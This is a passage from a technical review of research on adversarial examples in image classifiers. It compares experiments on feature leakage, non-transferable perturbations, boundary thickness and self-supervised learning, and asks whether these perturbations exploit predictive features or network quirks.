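Even a correlation of 0.1 can matter, because a simple classifier's answers may depend only on its sign. Suppose the new classifier multiplies this feature by a single weight and answers "cat" if the result is positive. Training will make the weight positive, because the feature correlates positively with the target. The classifier then answers "cat" for every cat and "dog" for every dog, which matches only about half of the labels in the relabelled training set but all of the labels in the clean test set. Leakage of a robust feature could therefore, in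 principle, produce a perfect correct-label score.

Leakage does not help in the same way when the targets are shifted, even with more than two classes. Suppose a robust feature measures how much an image looks like a deer, and is 1 for deer and 0 for everything else. In the shifted-target set, the attack pushes cats towards "deer", which raises their value to 0.1, and pushes deer towards "dog", which lowers theirs to 0.9. The new classifier could learn that a slight resemblance to a deer means "deer". But a clean deer in the test set has a value of 1, and the training images closest to that value were labelled "dog", so the feature still leads to the shifted label.

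### Goh's measurement of leakage

Goh wanted to measure how much class information had leaked into robust features of the CIFAR-10 sets. His features were the ten class scores of a linear classifier trained to be robust. Each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. He chose these scores because the worst-case effect of a perturbation on a weighted sum follows directly from the weights, so their robustness can be proved. By contrast, a neural network that resists one attack might still fail against a better one.

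The 2019 definitions cover only two classes, so Goh proposed two ways to extend them to ten. The first requires the feature's average agreement with at least one class to stay at or above zero even when an attacker can change each image by up to 0.25 in L2. The second requires the feature to come from a classifier whose predictions stay the same for at least 80% of test images under any change of that size. The ten features satisfy both conditions.

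He then trained new linear classifiers on the relabelled sets, giving them only these ten numbers for each image. On the clean CIFAR-10 test set with the true labels, the classifier trained with random targets scored 23.5%, and the one trained with shifted targets scored 6.81%.

Robust features leak into the random-target set, since the classifier had no other source of information and reached 23.5% accuracy, much better than guessing. Goh calls this result a weak lower bound on the leakage. Linear classifiers do far worse than neural networks on CIFAR-10 even with correct labels, and their ten weighted sums cannot represent something like the shape of an ear. He suggests that features from a robust neural network might reveal more leakage.

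It is less clear how much of the original result this explains. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the random-target score for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 score was 63.3%. Subtracting the 10% expected from guessing leaves 13.5 points for the leaked features and 53.3 for the full network. Leakage could therefore explain at least about a quarter of the full network's above-chance accuracy, although the network may have recognised the same images by their non-robust features instead.

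The perturbation sizes also differ. Goh certified his features against changes of length 0.25, but the attack that produced the CIFAR-10 sets could make changes of length up to 0.5, and the features might not count as robust at that limit. The shifted-target result makes this less of a worry. If the attack had reversed the ten features in most images, they would have predicted the correct class in the clean test images, and the second linear classifier should have scored above 10%. It scored 6.81%, which suggests that the features mostly stayed associated with the wrong labels.

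Ilyas and colleagues also built a random-target set with an adversarially trained source model. The new classifier's correct-label score was 25.2%, compared with 63.3% for the standard source model. PGD could gain little by changing the adversarially trained model's fragile features, so it had to change mostly robust ones. An attack aimed mainly at robust features should leak at least as much robust information as one that can rely on fragile ones. If so, leakage alone is unlikely to account for a score of 63.3%. The 25.2% is close to Goh's 23.5%, but this is partly a coincidence, because the first figure comes from a neural network trained on perturbations aimed at robust features and the second from a linear classifier trained on perturbations aimed at whatever features a standard network uses.

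That last step is an inference, and the random-target experiment can't test it directly. Goh recommends caution with the random-target scores and considers the shifted-target results to be "on stronger footing". He found no evidence of leakage in the shifted-target set and thinks it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy there. Engstrom and colleagues accept that leakage occurs with random targets, but they still value that experiment because it shows that a network can learn to classify real photographs from images whose labels look meaningless to a person.

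### Mixtures of useful and useless parts

Goh's second objection concerns mixtures such as f₃ in the toy images. Under the 2019 definition these are useful, non-robust features, although their useful part is robust and their fragile part is useless. He built one from CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs by taking a weighted average of two linear features.

If standard networks relied only on such mixtures, useful non-robust features would be little more than an artefact of the definition. Accuracy would come from the robust patterns, while the noise would make the networks vulnerable. Designers could then hope to remove the noise without losing any accuracy.

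Goh and Engstrom et al. agree that the shifted-target experiment rules out mixtures as the full explanation, because the attack leaves the useful part of a mixture attached to the wrong label. If the standard source model had relied only on mixtures, the new classifier's correct-label score on CIFAR-10 should have been 10% or lower, but it was 43.7%.

Some of the features in a standard network could still be mixtures. Their useful parts would point to the shifted label in the relabelled set, which may be part of why 16.2% of test images received that label. The experiment also doesn't provide a definition that separates mixtures from truly predictive fragile features. Goh describes finding a concise one as an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agree that their framework needs a more precise definition.

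## Perturbations built to carry no usable class signal

Nakkiran tested whether every perturbation that fools a standard network carries useful class information, which the comparison with an adversarially trained source model could not show. The test used an attack that fools a standard network almost every time without changing the patterns that other networks use. If all perturbations that fool a standard network were informative, a new classifier should learn as much from images made with this attack as from images made with ordinary PGD.

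### An attack on one network that spares ten others

PGD may add features of the target class to an image as a by-product. For example, aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so a gradient that makes a network classify a photograph of a dog as a plane probably also makes the photograph slightly bluer. Nakkiran therefore pictured each PGD step as having two parts, one that moves the image towards real pictures of the target class and one that exploits quirks of the attacked network. He wanted to keep only the second part.

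He trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 as the source model. He then trained ten more ResNet-18s on the same images, each from new random starting values. The attack searches for an image that the source model assigns to the target class t while the other ten networks still assign it to the true class y. To do this, it minimises the sum of two losses:

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y).

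Here f is the source model and f₁ to f₁₀ are the other networks. The first term is the loss that ordinary targeted PGD minimises. The second is low when the other networks recognise the real object. One round of the attack is

x_next = Π( x_now − α · [ ∇L(f, x_now, t) + average over i of ∇L(f_i, x_now, y) ] ),

with the usual adjustment of the step to the L2 or L∞ limit.

In the toy images, suppose all eleven networks use x₂, the fragile number that distinguishes cats from dogs, and each also puts a large weight on a random number of its own. Ordinary PGD changes both x₂ and the source model's random number. The combined loss penalises perturbations that make the other ten networks misclassify the image, as reversing x₂ would, so the attack changes only the source model's random number.

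Nakkiran also tried subtracting the gradient that would push the other networks towards the target class. This worked well for small perturbations, but the combined loss was easier to minimise when larger perturbations were allowed.

The attack could have found images that suit these ten networks and still fool an eleventh. To check, he trained another ResNet-18 that had played no part in the search and counted how often it also chose the target class:

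| Limit | Attack | Source model chooses the target | New network chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| L∞, 8/255 | Combined loss | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2, 2.5 | Ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2, 2.5 | Combined loss | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The last column shows the rate of targeted transfer, which is how often a perturbation computed against one network produces the same wrong answer in another. The combined loss nearly eliminated targeted transfer, and it lowered the success rate against the source model by less than one percentage point in the L2 case and exactly one point in the L∞ case.

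### Training on the non-transferable images

Nakkiran built shifted-target sets with both attacks, trained a new classifier on each set and scored it on the clean CIFAR-10 test images:

| Limit | Attack | Correct-label score | Shifted-label score | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% | 35.9% |
| L∞, 8/255 | Combined loss | 2.5% | 75.9% | 21.6% |
| L2, 2.5 | Ordinary PGD | 33.2% | 27.3% | 39.5% |
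| L2, 2.5 | Combined loss | 2.8% | 70.8% | 26.4% |

After training on non-transferable perturbations, the new classifier labelled cats as deer and classified fewer than 3% of the test images correctly. With the earlier rough correction for guessing, about 19% of predictions follow reversed non-robust features under ordinary L∞ PGD and 28% under ordinary L2 PGD. With the combined loss, both figures are zero.

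The scores resemble those Ilyas and colleagues obtained with an adversarially trained source model, but here the source model was an ordinary network, and the attack fooled it about 99% of the time. A perturbation can therefore fool a standard network without helping a new one learn the classes.

The results for ordinary PGD also complicate the original finding. In the 2019 study, the correct-label score (43.7%) was well above the shifted-label score (16.2%). In Nakkiran's experiments, the correct-label score was only slightly higher than the shifted-label score under L2 PGD, and lower under L∞ PGD. Of the test images that received one of these two labels, the classifier labelled 73% correctly in the 2019 study, 55% in Nakkiran's L2 experiment and 37% in his L∞ experiment.

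Several differences could explain this. His L2 limit was five times the original one, and his L∞ limit constrains the perturbation in a different way. He also used a smaller network and refined each image with ten attack steps instead of a hundred. Engstrom and colleagues report that he found the effect easy to reproduce under many variations, but its size depends on the set-up.

This limits Engstrom and colleagues' argument that PGD must add more than a faint trace of the target class. Their argument rests on their own classifier favouring correct labels, and his L∞ attack reversed that result, so the argument does not extend to every PGD attack. Even so, with the same photographs, labels and limit, ordinary L∞ PGD produced a correct-label score over nine times as high as the combined loss did, so the ordinary PGD perturbations must have contained usable class information.

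### Replication with random targets

Besides protecting shared features, the second term of the combined loss may strengthen features of the true class, because it rewards any change that makes the other networks more confident of that class. In a cat image relabelled "deer", a faint cat pattern could become stronger. The new classifier would learn that this pattern means "deer", which would lower the correct-label score further. Random targets largely avoid this problem because the strengthened cat pattern appears under all ten labels.

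Crawford and colleagues ran the test with both kinds of target. They rebuilt the two original CIFAR-10 sets with ordinary PGD, then made non-transferable versions with an adapted form of the combined loss. The new classifiers had these correct-label scores:

| Targets | Ordinary PGD | Non-transferable perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Shifted | 33.4% | 7.8% |

The score of 62.0% is close to the original 63.3%, while 33.4% is about ten points below the original score for shifted targets. With random targets, the visible objects don't mislead the new classifier, so its score of 11.3% means that it learned almost nothing useful from the non-transferable perturbations either. This rules out a strengthened true-class pattern as the main reason for the low scores.

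The 7.8% is still higher than the 2.5% and 2.8% in the 2019 experiments. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that some non-robust features may leak into the images despite the extra loss term. They compared each attacked network with four others rather than ten, which may have left more room for leakage.

### Black and white squares

A separate experiment by Nakkiran shows how a network can become vulnerable when the data contain no fragile pattern that predicts the class. The images are the same size as CIFAR-10's and are either white, with every value near +1, or black, with every value near −1. Each value has random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the images are mislabelled.

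A linear classifier can tell the two colours apart perfectly even when an attacker changes every value by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, but a change of 0.01 per value reversed its answer on almost every test image.

He attributes the vulnerability to overfitting. About 1,000 of the training images have wrong labels, and a mislabelled white square differs from a correctly labelled one only in its pixel noise. To fit both, the network has to give opposite answers to nearly identical images, so its output must change steeply over very short distances. An attacker can exploit this steepness anywhere near the data. The network was still robust after one pass through the training set, before it had learned the wrong labels. The vulnerability required both the pixel noise and the wrong labels.

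Engstrom and colleagues accept that the squares demonstrate that overfitting can cause adversarial vulnerability. They say the example also supports their view that the data matter, because the same kind of network stays robust on these images when the labels are clean or when it does not overfit. Since the wrong labels were part of the design, the experiment does not show how much overfitting contributes to vulnerability on CIFAR-10.

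### Features, bugs or both

Nakkiran framed the dispute as a choice between two "worlds" that the original researchers had described to him. In World 1, adversarial perturbations exploit only bugs, the quirks of a trained network. In World 2, they exploit features that help identify real members of the target class, so the perturbations should also affect other networks that have learned to recognise that class.

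Many readers took the 2019 paper to mean that World 2 is the correct description. Nakkiran concludes that both descriptions are correct: "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well." Which kind an attacker finds depends on the search method.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues say they did not intend to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that these examples result purely from the dataset. They cite earlier theoretical work in which vulnerability comes from overfitting or high-dimensional geometry, and say their experiments do not rule out those causes. The choice of model also matters, because a dataset may contain predictive but fragile features that only some architectures can learn.

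They claim that fixing bugs will not be enough as long as some adversarial examples come from features that help with classification. This can be true even if other adversarial examples come from bugs. Ilyas and colleagues make the same point in a footnote to their paper, citing the non-transferable perturbations as examples that do not exploit non-robust features.

The stronger reading had some basis in the paper's wording, however. The title says adversarial examples are "not bugs", and the introduction calls vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise. Nakkiran's results count against that claim if it is meant to cover all adversarial examples, but they don't contradict the narrower one.

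Engstrom and colleagues also argue that his results support their explanation of transfer. If perturbations transfer between networks because both networks use the same fragile features, then perturbations that do not transfer should contain few of those features and teach a new classifier little. The combined loss produced perturbations with both properties. Engstrom and colleagues added the result to their earlier plot of transfer rates against test accuracy, and it fell on the existing trend line.

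This result is consistent with the feature account but is not a severe test of it. The attack suppressed transfer by design, so the only open question was whether learning would disappear too. Perturbations that transferred well but taught a new classifier nothing would be harder for the account to explain, because they would show that networks can share quirks.

### Testing perturbations with random image changes

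Neither side in 2019 had counted how many ordinary perturbations exploit features and how many exploit bugs. Crawford and colleagues set out to separate the two. They define "adversarial bugs" as adversarial images that fool a network without adding or removing predictive features of the data.

One of their tests uses data augmentation. They trained their networks on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured copies of the images, which encourages a network to rely on features that survive such changes. A perturbation that alters those features should still have its effect after the image is changed in these ways, but a small rotation or shift may remove the effect of one that depends on a quirk.

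Crawford and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 test images towards random wrong classes with 100 steps of PGD and an L∞ limit of 16/255. They made a second set of non-transferable images. They then applied the random changes and recorded how the attacked network classified the results:

| Images | Target class | Original class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary PGD, after random changes | 95.1% | 4.5% |
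| Non-transferable | 98.1% | 2.4% |
| Non-transferable, after random changes | 3.9% | 85.7% |

Neither kind of perturbation was designed to withstand the random changes. The ordinary PGD perturbations still worked after them, but most of the non-transferable ones stopped working even on the network they were made for.

The predictions may return to the original class partly because of how the images were constructed. The combined loss keeps the evidence for the true class strong enough that the other networks still classify the images correctly, so this evidence can determine the prediction once the random changes disrupt the perturbation. That would not explain why random changes disrupt the non-transferable perturbations so easily.

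### How the mix changes with attack strength

To classify individual images, Crawford and colleagues used the ensemble measure described earlier. They write it as

JS_Δ = JS( F(x_clean), F(x_adv) ) / ρ.

F is the average prediction of the four copies of the attacked network. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Dividing by ρ, the typical distance between clean images of the two classes, corrects for the larger distances that more confident networks produce.

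Suppose the four networks typically give clean cats a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "deer", and clean deer the reverse. If an attack lowers the probability of "cat" for one photograph from 90% to 88%, the measure is about 0.04. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the measure is 1.

The table below gives the percentage of successful attacks with a value below 0.1 on CIFAR-10. It covers three networks, one trained normally, one trained adversarially, and one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (explained below). A dash means the researchers did not tabulate that strength for that network.

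| L∞ limit | Standard training | Sharpness-aware | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For the standard network, bugs make up most of the successful attacks at the smallest limit and almost none at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a predictive feature, and that PGD tends to alter predictive features once the limit allows it. They found the same trend on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where bugs' share of successful attacks fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

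The adversarially trained network shows the same pattern at much larger limits. Its percentages look high partly because few attacks succeeded. At 5/255 it classified 78.8% of the images correctly, so the 42.8% is calculated over only about a fifth of the test set.

PGD finds almost no bugs at 8/255, but they do exist. At the same limit, Nakkiran's attack fooled its source model on 98.6% of images with almost no transfer to other models. A defence that stopped only the perturbations PGD usually finds could therefore leave an attacker with plenty of others.

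The result also depends on the choice of 0.1 as the cut-off. At 3/255, 39.6% of the successful attacks on the standard network fall below 0.1, but only 14.3% fall below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues think bugs and features probably lie on a continuous scale, with many perturbations using some of each. A value just above 0.1 means only that the other networks' predictions moved noticeably, not that those networks now predict the target class. This may be why ordinary L∞ PGD at 8/255 can almost always alter shared features but, in the 2019 experiment, made a new network predict the target class only about half the time.

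The measure also depends on the assumption that networks with different random starting values learn the same predictive features but have different bugs. Crawford and colleagues note that this may fail for architectures or datasets where training runs vary widely. If all five networks shared a bug, the measure would count it as a feature.

### Removing bugs without removing features

Crawford and colleagues also examined how the loss for the target class changes around adversarial images. Around a non-transferable image, the loss forms a narrow pit, so a small random change to the image is enough to leave it. The loss around images with altered shared features is about as smooth as it is around clean photographs. The narrow pits fit the squares experiment, in which overfitting made the network's output change steeply.

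Sharpness-aware minimisation discourages such steepness by lowering the worst loss among parameter values near the current ones, instead of the loss at the current values as in standard training. It roughly halved the share of bugs at 1/255 and 3/255, but it did not make the predictive features harder to alter. The smallest L2 change that altered them averaged 0.38, the same as for standard training.

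The benefit was limited to weak attacks. At 1/255, the network's accuracy rose from 66.5% with standard training to 79.1%. At 3/255 it rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%, and at 5/255 both networks scored 0.7%. These results support the narrower claim, in the original researchers' reply, that reducing the number of bugs helps a little but leaves the network vulnerable through features it uses to classify correctly.

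### Interference as a third explanation

Features and bugs may not be the only options. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that vulnerability may come mainly from superposition, the overlapping storage of features introduced earlier. If an attack activates feature i by an amount a_i, and that feature overlaps with the target feature by o_i, the target receives a total of

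a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + … + a_m o_m.

Many tiny products can add up to a large sum. For example, 200 features activated by 0.1, each with an overlap of 0.05, add 1.0 to the target.

In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a network more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They also studied a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. They could not directly change the amount of superposition in this network, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability comes from superposition.

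They explain the relabelling result by proposing that perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but they did not train a classifier on relabelled images in any of their experiments. Such combinations could help a new network classify clean photographs only if the interfering features also occur in real members of the target class, or if the new network stores its features with similar overlaps. The first possibility is close to Ilyas and colleagues' account. Under the second, transfer would depend on how similarly the two networks arrange their features, and Nakkiran's perturbations could be cases of interference peculiar to one network.

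## Results across architectures, training settings and learning methods

In most of the experiments so far, a ResNet produced the perturbations and another ResNet learned from them. If the perturbations contain patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs, networks with other architectures should be able to learn from them too. How much they learn should depend on which patterns the source model uses.

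### Five architectures

Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the same shifted-target set, which they had made with a standard ResNet-50. Architectures with higher correct-label scores also had higher transfer rates, where the transfer rate is how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture.

The two measurements come from separate networks, one trained on clean photographs and one on the relabelled images. The link between the measurements fits the earlier explanation that perturbations transfer between networks that use the same non-robust features.

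The first comparison counted any wrong answer as a successful transfer, so an architecture that was merely sensitive to noise could appear to share the ResNet-50's features. Nakkiran suggested repeating the comparison with targeted attacks, and the repeat showed the same relationship.

Five architectures can be ranked in 120 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly less than 1% of the time. A close match is unlikely to be luck, but five points allow only a rough estimate of how strong the relationship is. If the measured correlation were 0.95, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true value would run from about 0.4 to almost 1.

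The comparison also doesn't show why some architectures did better. They may be more similar to the ResNet-50, or they may learn more from any set of images. Repeating the comparison with several source models would help to tell which. If similarity is the main reason, the ranking should change with the source model, rather than the same architecture always coming first. Nakkiran extended the trend to transfer rates near zero using non-transferable perturbations, but he changed the attack and not the architecture.

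Shared quirks are a less likely explanation, because learning them would not raise the correct-label score. Ilyas and colleagues also changed the architecture in their companion experiment, which altered one image to reproduce a network's internal response to another. They got the same results, which is evidence against the idea that the altered images merely encode the source model's parameters.

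There is less evidence from larger images and newer architectures. The 2026 replications described earlier used CIFAR-10 and five sets of small medical images. Experiments from 2019 and 2021 used the largest photographs, which came from nine-class versions of ImageNet. None of this evidence comes from a recent run with all thousand ImageNet classes or with a large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), so the size of the effect at that scale remains uncertain.

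### How the source model's training affects the score

The perturbations also depend on the source model's training. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* describes an experiment that changed only this training and kept the architectures and the attack fixed.

Boundary thickness measures how gradually a network's prediction changes between two classes. To calculate it, the researchers took a training image x_r and an adversarial version x_s that the network assigned to another class. They then followed the straight line from one to the other and recorded g, the probability of the original class minus the probability of the other class. The thickness is the average over many images of

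‖x_r − x_s‖ × (share of the line on which α < g < β).

The usual settings are α = 0 and β = 0.75, so the measure covers the part of the line where the network favours the original class but isn't very confident. If the two images are 1.0 apart and g lies between 0 and 0.75 on a fifth of the line, that pair contributes 0.2. For a two-class linear classifier with weights of length ‖w‖, the formula gives about 1.95/‖w‖ if the line crosses both values of g, so a thin boundary means that the output changes steeply.

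The researchers trained ResNet-56 source models on CIFAR-10 in four ways. The first was standard training with weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. The second omitted weight decay, the third used a learning rate of 0.003 instead of 0.1, and the fourth used mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with their labels blended in the same proportion.

They then made random-target sets with 100 steps of PGD and an L2 limit of 2.0, and trained a smaller ResNet-20 on each set. They repeated this eight times for each source model. The ResNet-20s had lower correct-label scores when their training sets came from source models with thicker boundaries.

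The source models' accuracy does not explain this. On clean test images, the standard model scored 94.3%, the mixup model 93.8%, the model without weight decay 91.8% and the model with the small learning rate 89.9%. The model without weight decay produced the highest correct-label score, although two of the others were more accurate.

The researchers conclude that a thick boundary "reduces non-robust features", but a low score may mean only that the attack used few of them. This second reading is closer to their tentative explanation, which is that thicker boundaries may be more complex, so the attack moves images in directions less related to the data.

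Their other experiments also suggest that a thick boundary does not make a network robust to adversarial attacks. Mixup gave thicker boundaries than standard training, but a ResNet-18 trained with it was only 2.0% accurate under L∞ attacks of size 8/255 and 6.3% accurate under attacks of size 4/255. A low relabelling score is therefore not good evidence that the source model is robust.

Here, source models with steeper outputs produced perturbations with more class information, whereas in Nakkiran's black and white squares, a steep output led to perturbations unrelated to the class. So steepness alone isn't enough to predict whether an attack will find features or bugs.

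### Relabelling examples from adversarial training

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues used relabelling to study robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising during adversarial training while accuracy on attacked test images falls. The problem typically begins when researchers lower the learning rate partway through training.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the network memorising fragile features. Suppose an attack adds a faint cat pattern to a training picture of a dog. At a high learning rate, the network often misclassifies such pictures, but at a lower rate it can fit them, and it learns that this particular cat pattern means "dog". An attacker can then exploit this false rule to make the network classify a test picture of a cat as a dog.

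This explanation assumes that the images produced during adversarial training contain patterns of the wrong class. To check this, the researchers saved an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network after 60 epochs and again after 1,000. They attacked the training images with 20 steps of untargeted PGD and an L∞ limit of 16/255, twice the limit used in training. They kept only the images that the network misclassified and labelled each with the wrong class the network had predicted.

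The attack succeeded on 78.38% of the images for the earlier network and 34.86% for the later one. The researchers used the same number of images for each network, which limits each new set to about 17,400. They then trained each saved network on its relabelled images for 30 more passes, without adversarial attacks. Both networks ended with more than 55% accuracy on clean test images. Control networks that continued training with random labels quickly fell to about 10%.

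The original test trains a new classifier from scratch, but here the saved network had already learned to classify clean images, and the new labels were its own predictions for the perturbed ones. It could fit these labels with little change to its parameters and keep some of its earlier ability. The random-label control doesn't rule this out, because random labels contradict the network's predictions and force it to change. Training a new network on the same relabelled images would have been a better control.

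The attack was also strong. Changing every pixel value by 16/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 3.5, seven times the original CIFAR-10 limit, so the attack may have altered features that count as robust at the smaller limit. These differences may explain why the result is so much higher than the 25.2% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with random targets and an adversarially trained source model.

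Wang and colleagues also note that untargeted attacks tend to push each class towards similar ones, so the visible object partly predicts the new label. They argue that this can only lower clean accuracy, since the new label is never the true one. The argument is sound for the visible object but does not account for the network's head start. The experiment is compatible with their account of robust overfitting, but it is only weak evidence that a network can learn the classes from the perturbations alone.

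### Learning without labels

All these networks learned by predicting labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn in other ways. They compared four methods, which they call paradigms:

- *Supervised learning* trains a network to predict the label of each image.
- *Contrastive learning* trains a network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same image and differently to other images. Li and colleagues used a method called SimCLR.
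- *Masked image modelling* hides parts of an image and trains a network to reconstruct them from the rest. They used a method called MAE, with a vision transformer.
- *Diffusion modelling* adds random noise to images and trains a network to remove it. They used a method called DDPM, with a U-Net, an architecture that outputs an image.

The last three are self-supervised, meaning they learn from the images without labels. Researchers often judge such a network by its internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for each image. They freeze the network and train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict labels from these numbers.

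Li and colleagues built their main training sets by copying features from one image into another, as in the companion experiment, rather than by using targeted attacks. They used an ordinarily trained supervised network for the non-robust sets and an adversarially trained one for the robust sets. They limited changes to the non-robust images to 0.5 in L2 but set no limit for the robust images.

They trained each of the four methods on each set, fitted a probe to the labels of the same set and tested it on clean images. They then divided the accuracy by the accuracy of the same method trained on ordinary images:

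relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the altered set / accuracy after training on ordinary images.

A value of 1 means that the altered set was as good as the ordinary one. They defined cross-paradigm usefulness as the lowest relative usefulness among the four methods. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column is plain accuracy for supervised learning, for comparison:

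| Training set | Contrastive learning | Lowest of four methods | Supervised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.854 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.823 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.407 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.396 |

One of the figures in the last row must be wrong, because the value given as the lowest is higher than the value for contrastive learning. Both figures are still far below the robust set's 0.672.

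Robust and non-robust sets are almost equally useful with supervised learning, but the non-robust sets are much worse with self-supervised learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", patterns that help with one training task but contain little information useful for others.

However, "largely useless" overstates the case for CIFAR-10. In a related experiment with contrastive learning, accuracy without an attack was 78.51%. If training on ordinary images gives roughly that accuracy, a relative usefulness of 0.433 corresponds to about 34%, compared with 10% for guessing. Even a relative usefulness of 0.307 is better than guessing if the same method scores above 33% on ordinary images.

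### Do the low scores come from the features or the method?

The design puts self-supervised methods at a disadvantage. A non-robust image may look like a truck but have the label "cat" because of a faint pattern. A supervised network has to learn this pattern, since the truck doesn't help predict the label. A self-supervised network is trained without the label and can do its task by representing the truck. The probe then has to predict "cat" from a representation that may omit the pattern, even if the pattern predicts cats very well in ordinary photographs.

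The robust sets don't have this problem, because each altered image resembles the image whose label it received. The comparison therefore reflects how visible the features are and whether the rest of the image matches the label, as well as how robust the features are. Architecture also varied between the learning methods. Contrastive and supervised learning both used ResNets, so architecture is unlikely to explain the gap between them, but masked image modelling and diffusion used other kinds of network.

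Li and colleagues also tested how well attacks transfer between networks trained on ordinary images, which avoids the problem with the altered training sets. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3) but poorly between networks trained with different learning methods. This is better evidence that different methods lead networks to use different fragile features.

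Part of the apparent separation comes from details of the training method. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Li and colleagues computed perturbations against the contrastive objective and measured how much they harmed classification. The standard attack lowered accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. Without the random image changes and extra network layer used in contrastive training, the attack lowered it to 59.76%. A simpler attack, which only pushed the perturbed image's representation away from the original's, lowered it to 33.20%. Transfer therefore improved as the attack became simpler, though an attack using the ordinary classification loss lowered accuracy much further, to 0.78%.

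Li and colleagues also built non-robust sets from the self-supervised networks. In one version they started from random noise, so there was no visible object to compete with the added pattern. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after each method learned from each set:

| Source of the pattern | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
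| Masked | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

In each row, the method that supplied the pattern learned the most from it. This was clearest for contrastive learning, which reached 60.02% on its own patterns, while supervised learning reached only 18.71% on them. The low supervised scores are informative because supervised training favours patterns that predict the labels. But contrastive learning did almost as well on masked image modelling's patterns as masked image modelling itself did, so the gaps between methods vary in size.

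These results also extend the original finding to networks trained without labels, since a contrastive network can learn to represent clean photographs from useful patterns added to noise. When the starting images were photographs, the contrastive score on contrastive patterns fell to 41.80%. This fits the idea that a self-supervised network learns less from the added pattern when it can also learn from visible objects.

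### A limit on the original claim

Li and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the claim that non-robust features are useful, but the 2019 definition of usefulness does not require every learning method to learn the feature. Since the non-robust sets still worked well for supervised learning, the new results limit the scope of the original finding but do not refute it.

The requirement that a useful feature help all four methods is also debatable. Colour can be a good clue to an animal's species, but a network trained to respond the same way to recoloured copies of an image is unlikely to learn to represent colour. If a feature is judged by its lowest score across the methods, this one method could make colour look nearly useless.

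Li and colleagues defend their stricter standard by comparing non-robust features to backdoors. A backdoor is a meaningless mark that someone adds to training images of one class, so that a network later assigns any image with the mark to that class. They argue that a pattern can determine a classifier's output without describing the object. The comparison is imperfect because non-robust features are already present in clean test photographs and help a network classify those photographs. Non-robust features may still be shortcuts in another sense, for example if they depend on how people collected or processed the images.

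Wang and colleagues, two of whom were also on Li and colleagues' team, take a similar view of the disagreement. They write that the finding does not conflict with their account of robust overfitting, which only requires non-robust features to be useful for classification.

The cross-method results also raise doubts about how robust the robust features are. Ilyas and colleagues found that standard training on a robust set produced a classifier with 21.85% accuracy under PGD at an L2 limit of 0.5. Li and colleagues measured 18.93% at the same limit with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is usually harder to withstand than PGD. With an L∞ limit of 4/255 and a robust set from a supervised network, they measured accuracies of 3.52% for supervised learning, 2.73% for masked image modelling and 0.23% for contrastive learning.

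Data augmentation also strongly affected these figures. When Li and colleagues trained supervised networks on a robust set without augmentation, accuracy under L2 attack was 8.24%. With random flips, crops and colour changes, it was 20.76%, while clean accuracy rose only from 77.82% to 82.51%. Training on images made from a robust network's features therefore does not guarantee that the new network will be robust, because robustness also depends on how that network learns.

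## Wrong labels without perturbations, and perturbations with correct labels

Researchers have also tried the two parts of the relabelling test, wrong labels and perturbed images, separately. Training on unperturbed images with wrong labels tests whether a new network needs the perturbations to learn the classes. Training on perturbed images with correct labels tests whether the perturbations alone can mislead a classifier.

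### Training on another network's mistakes

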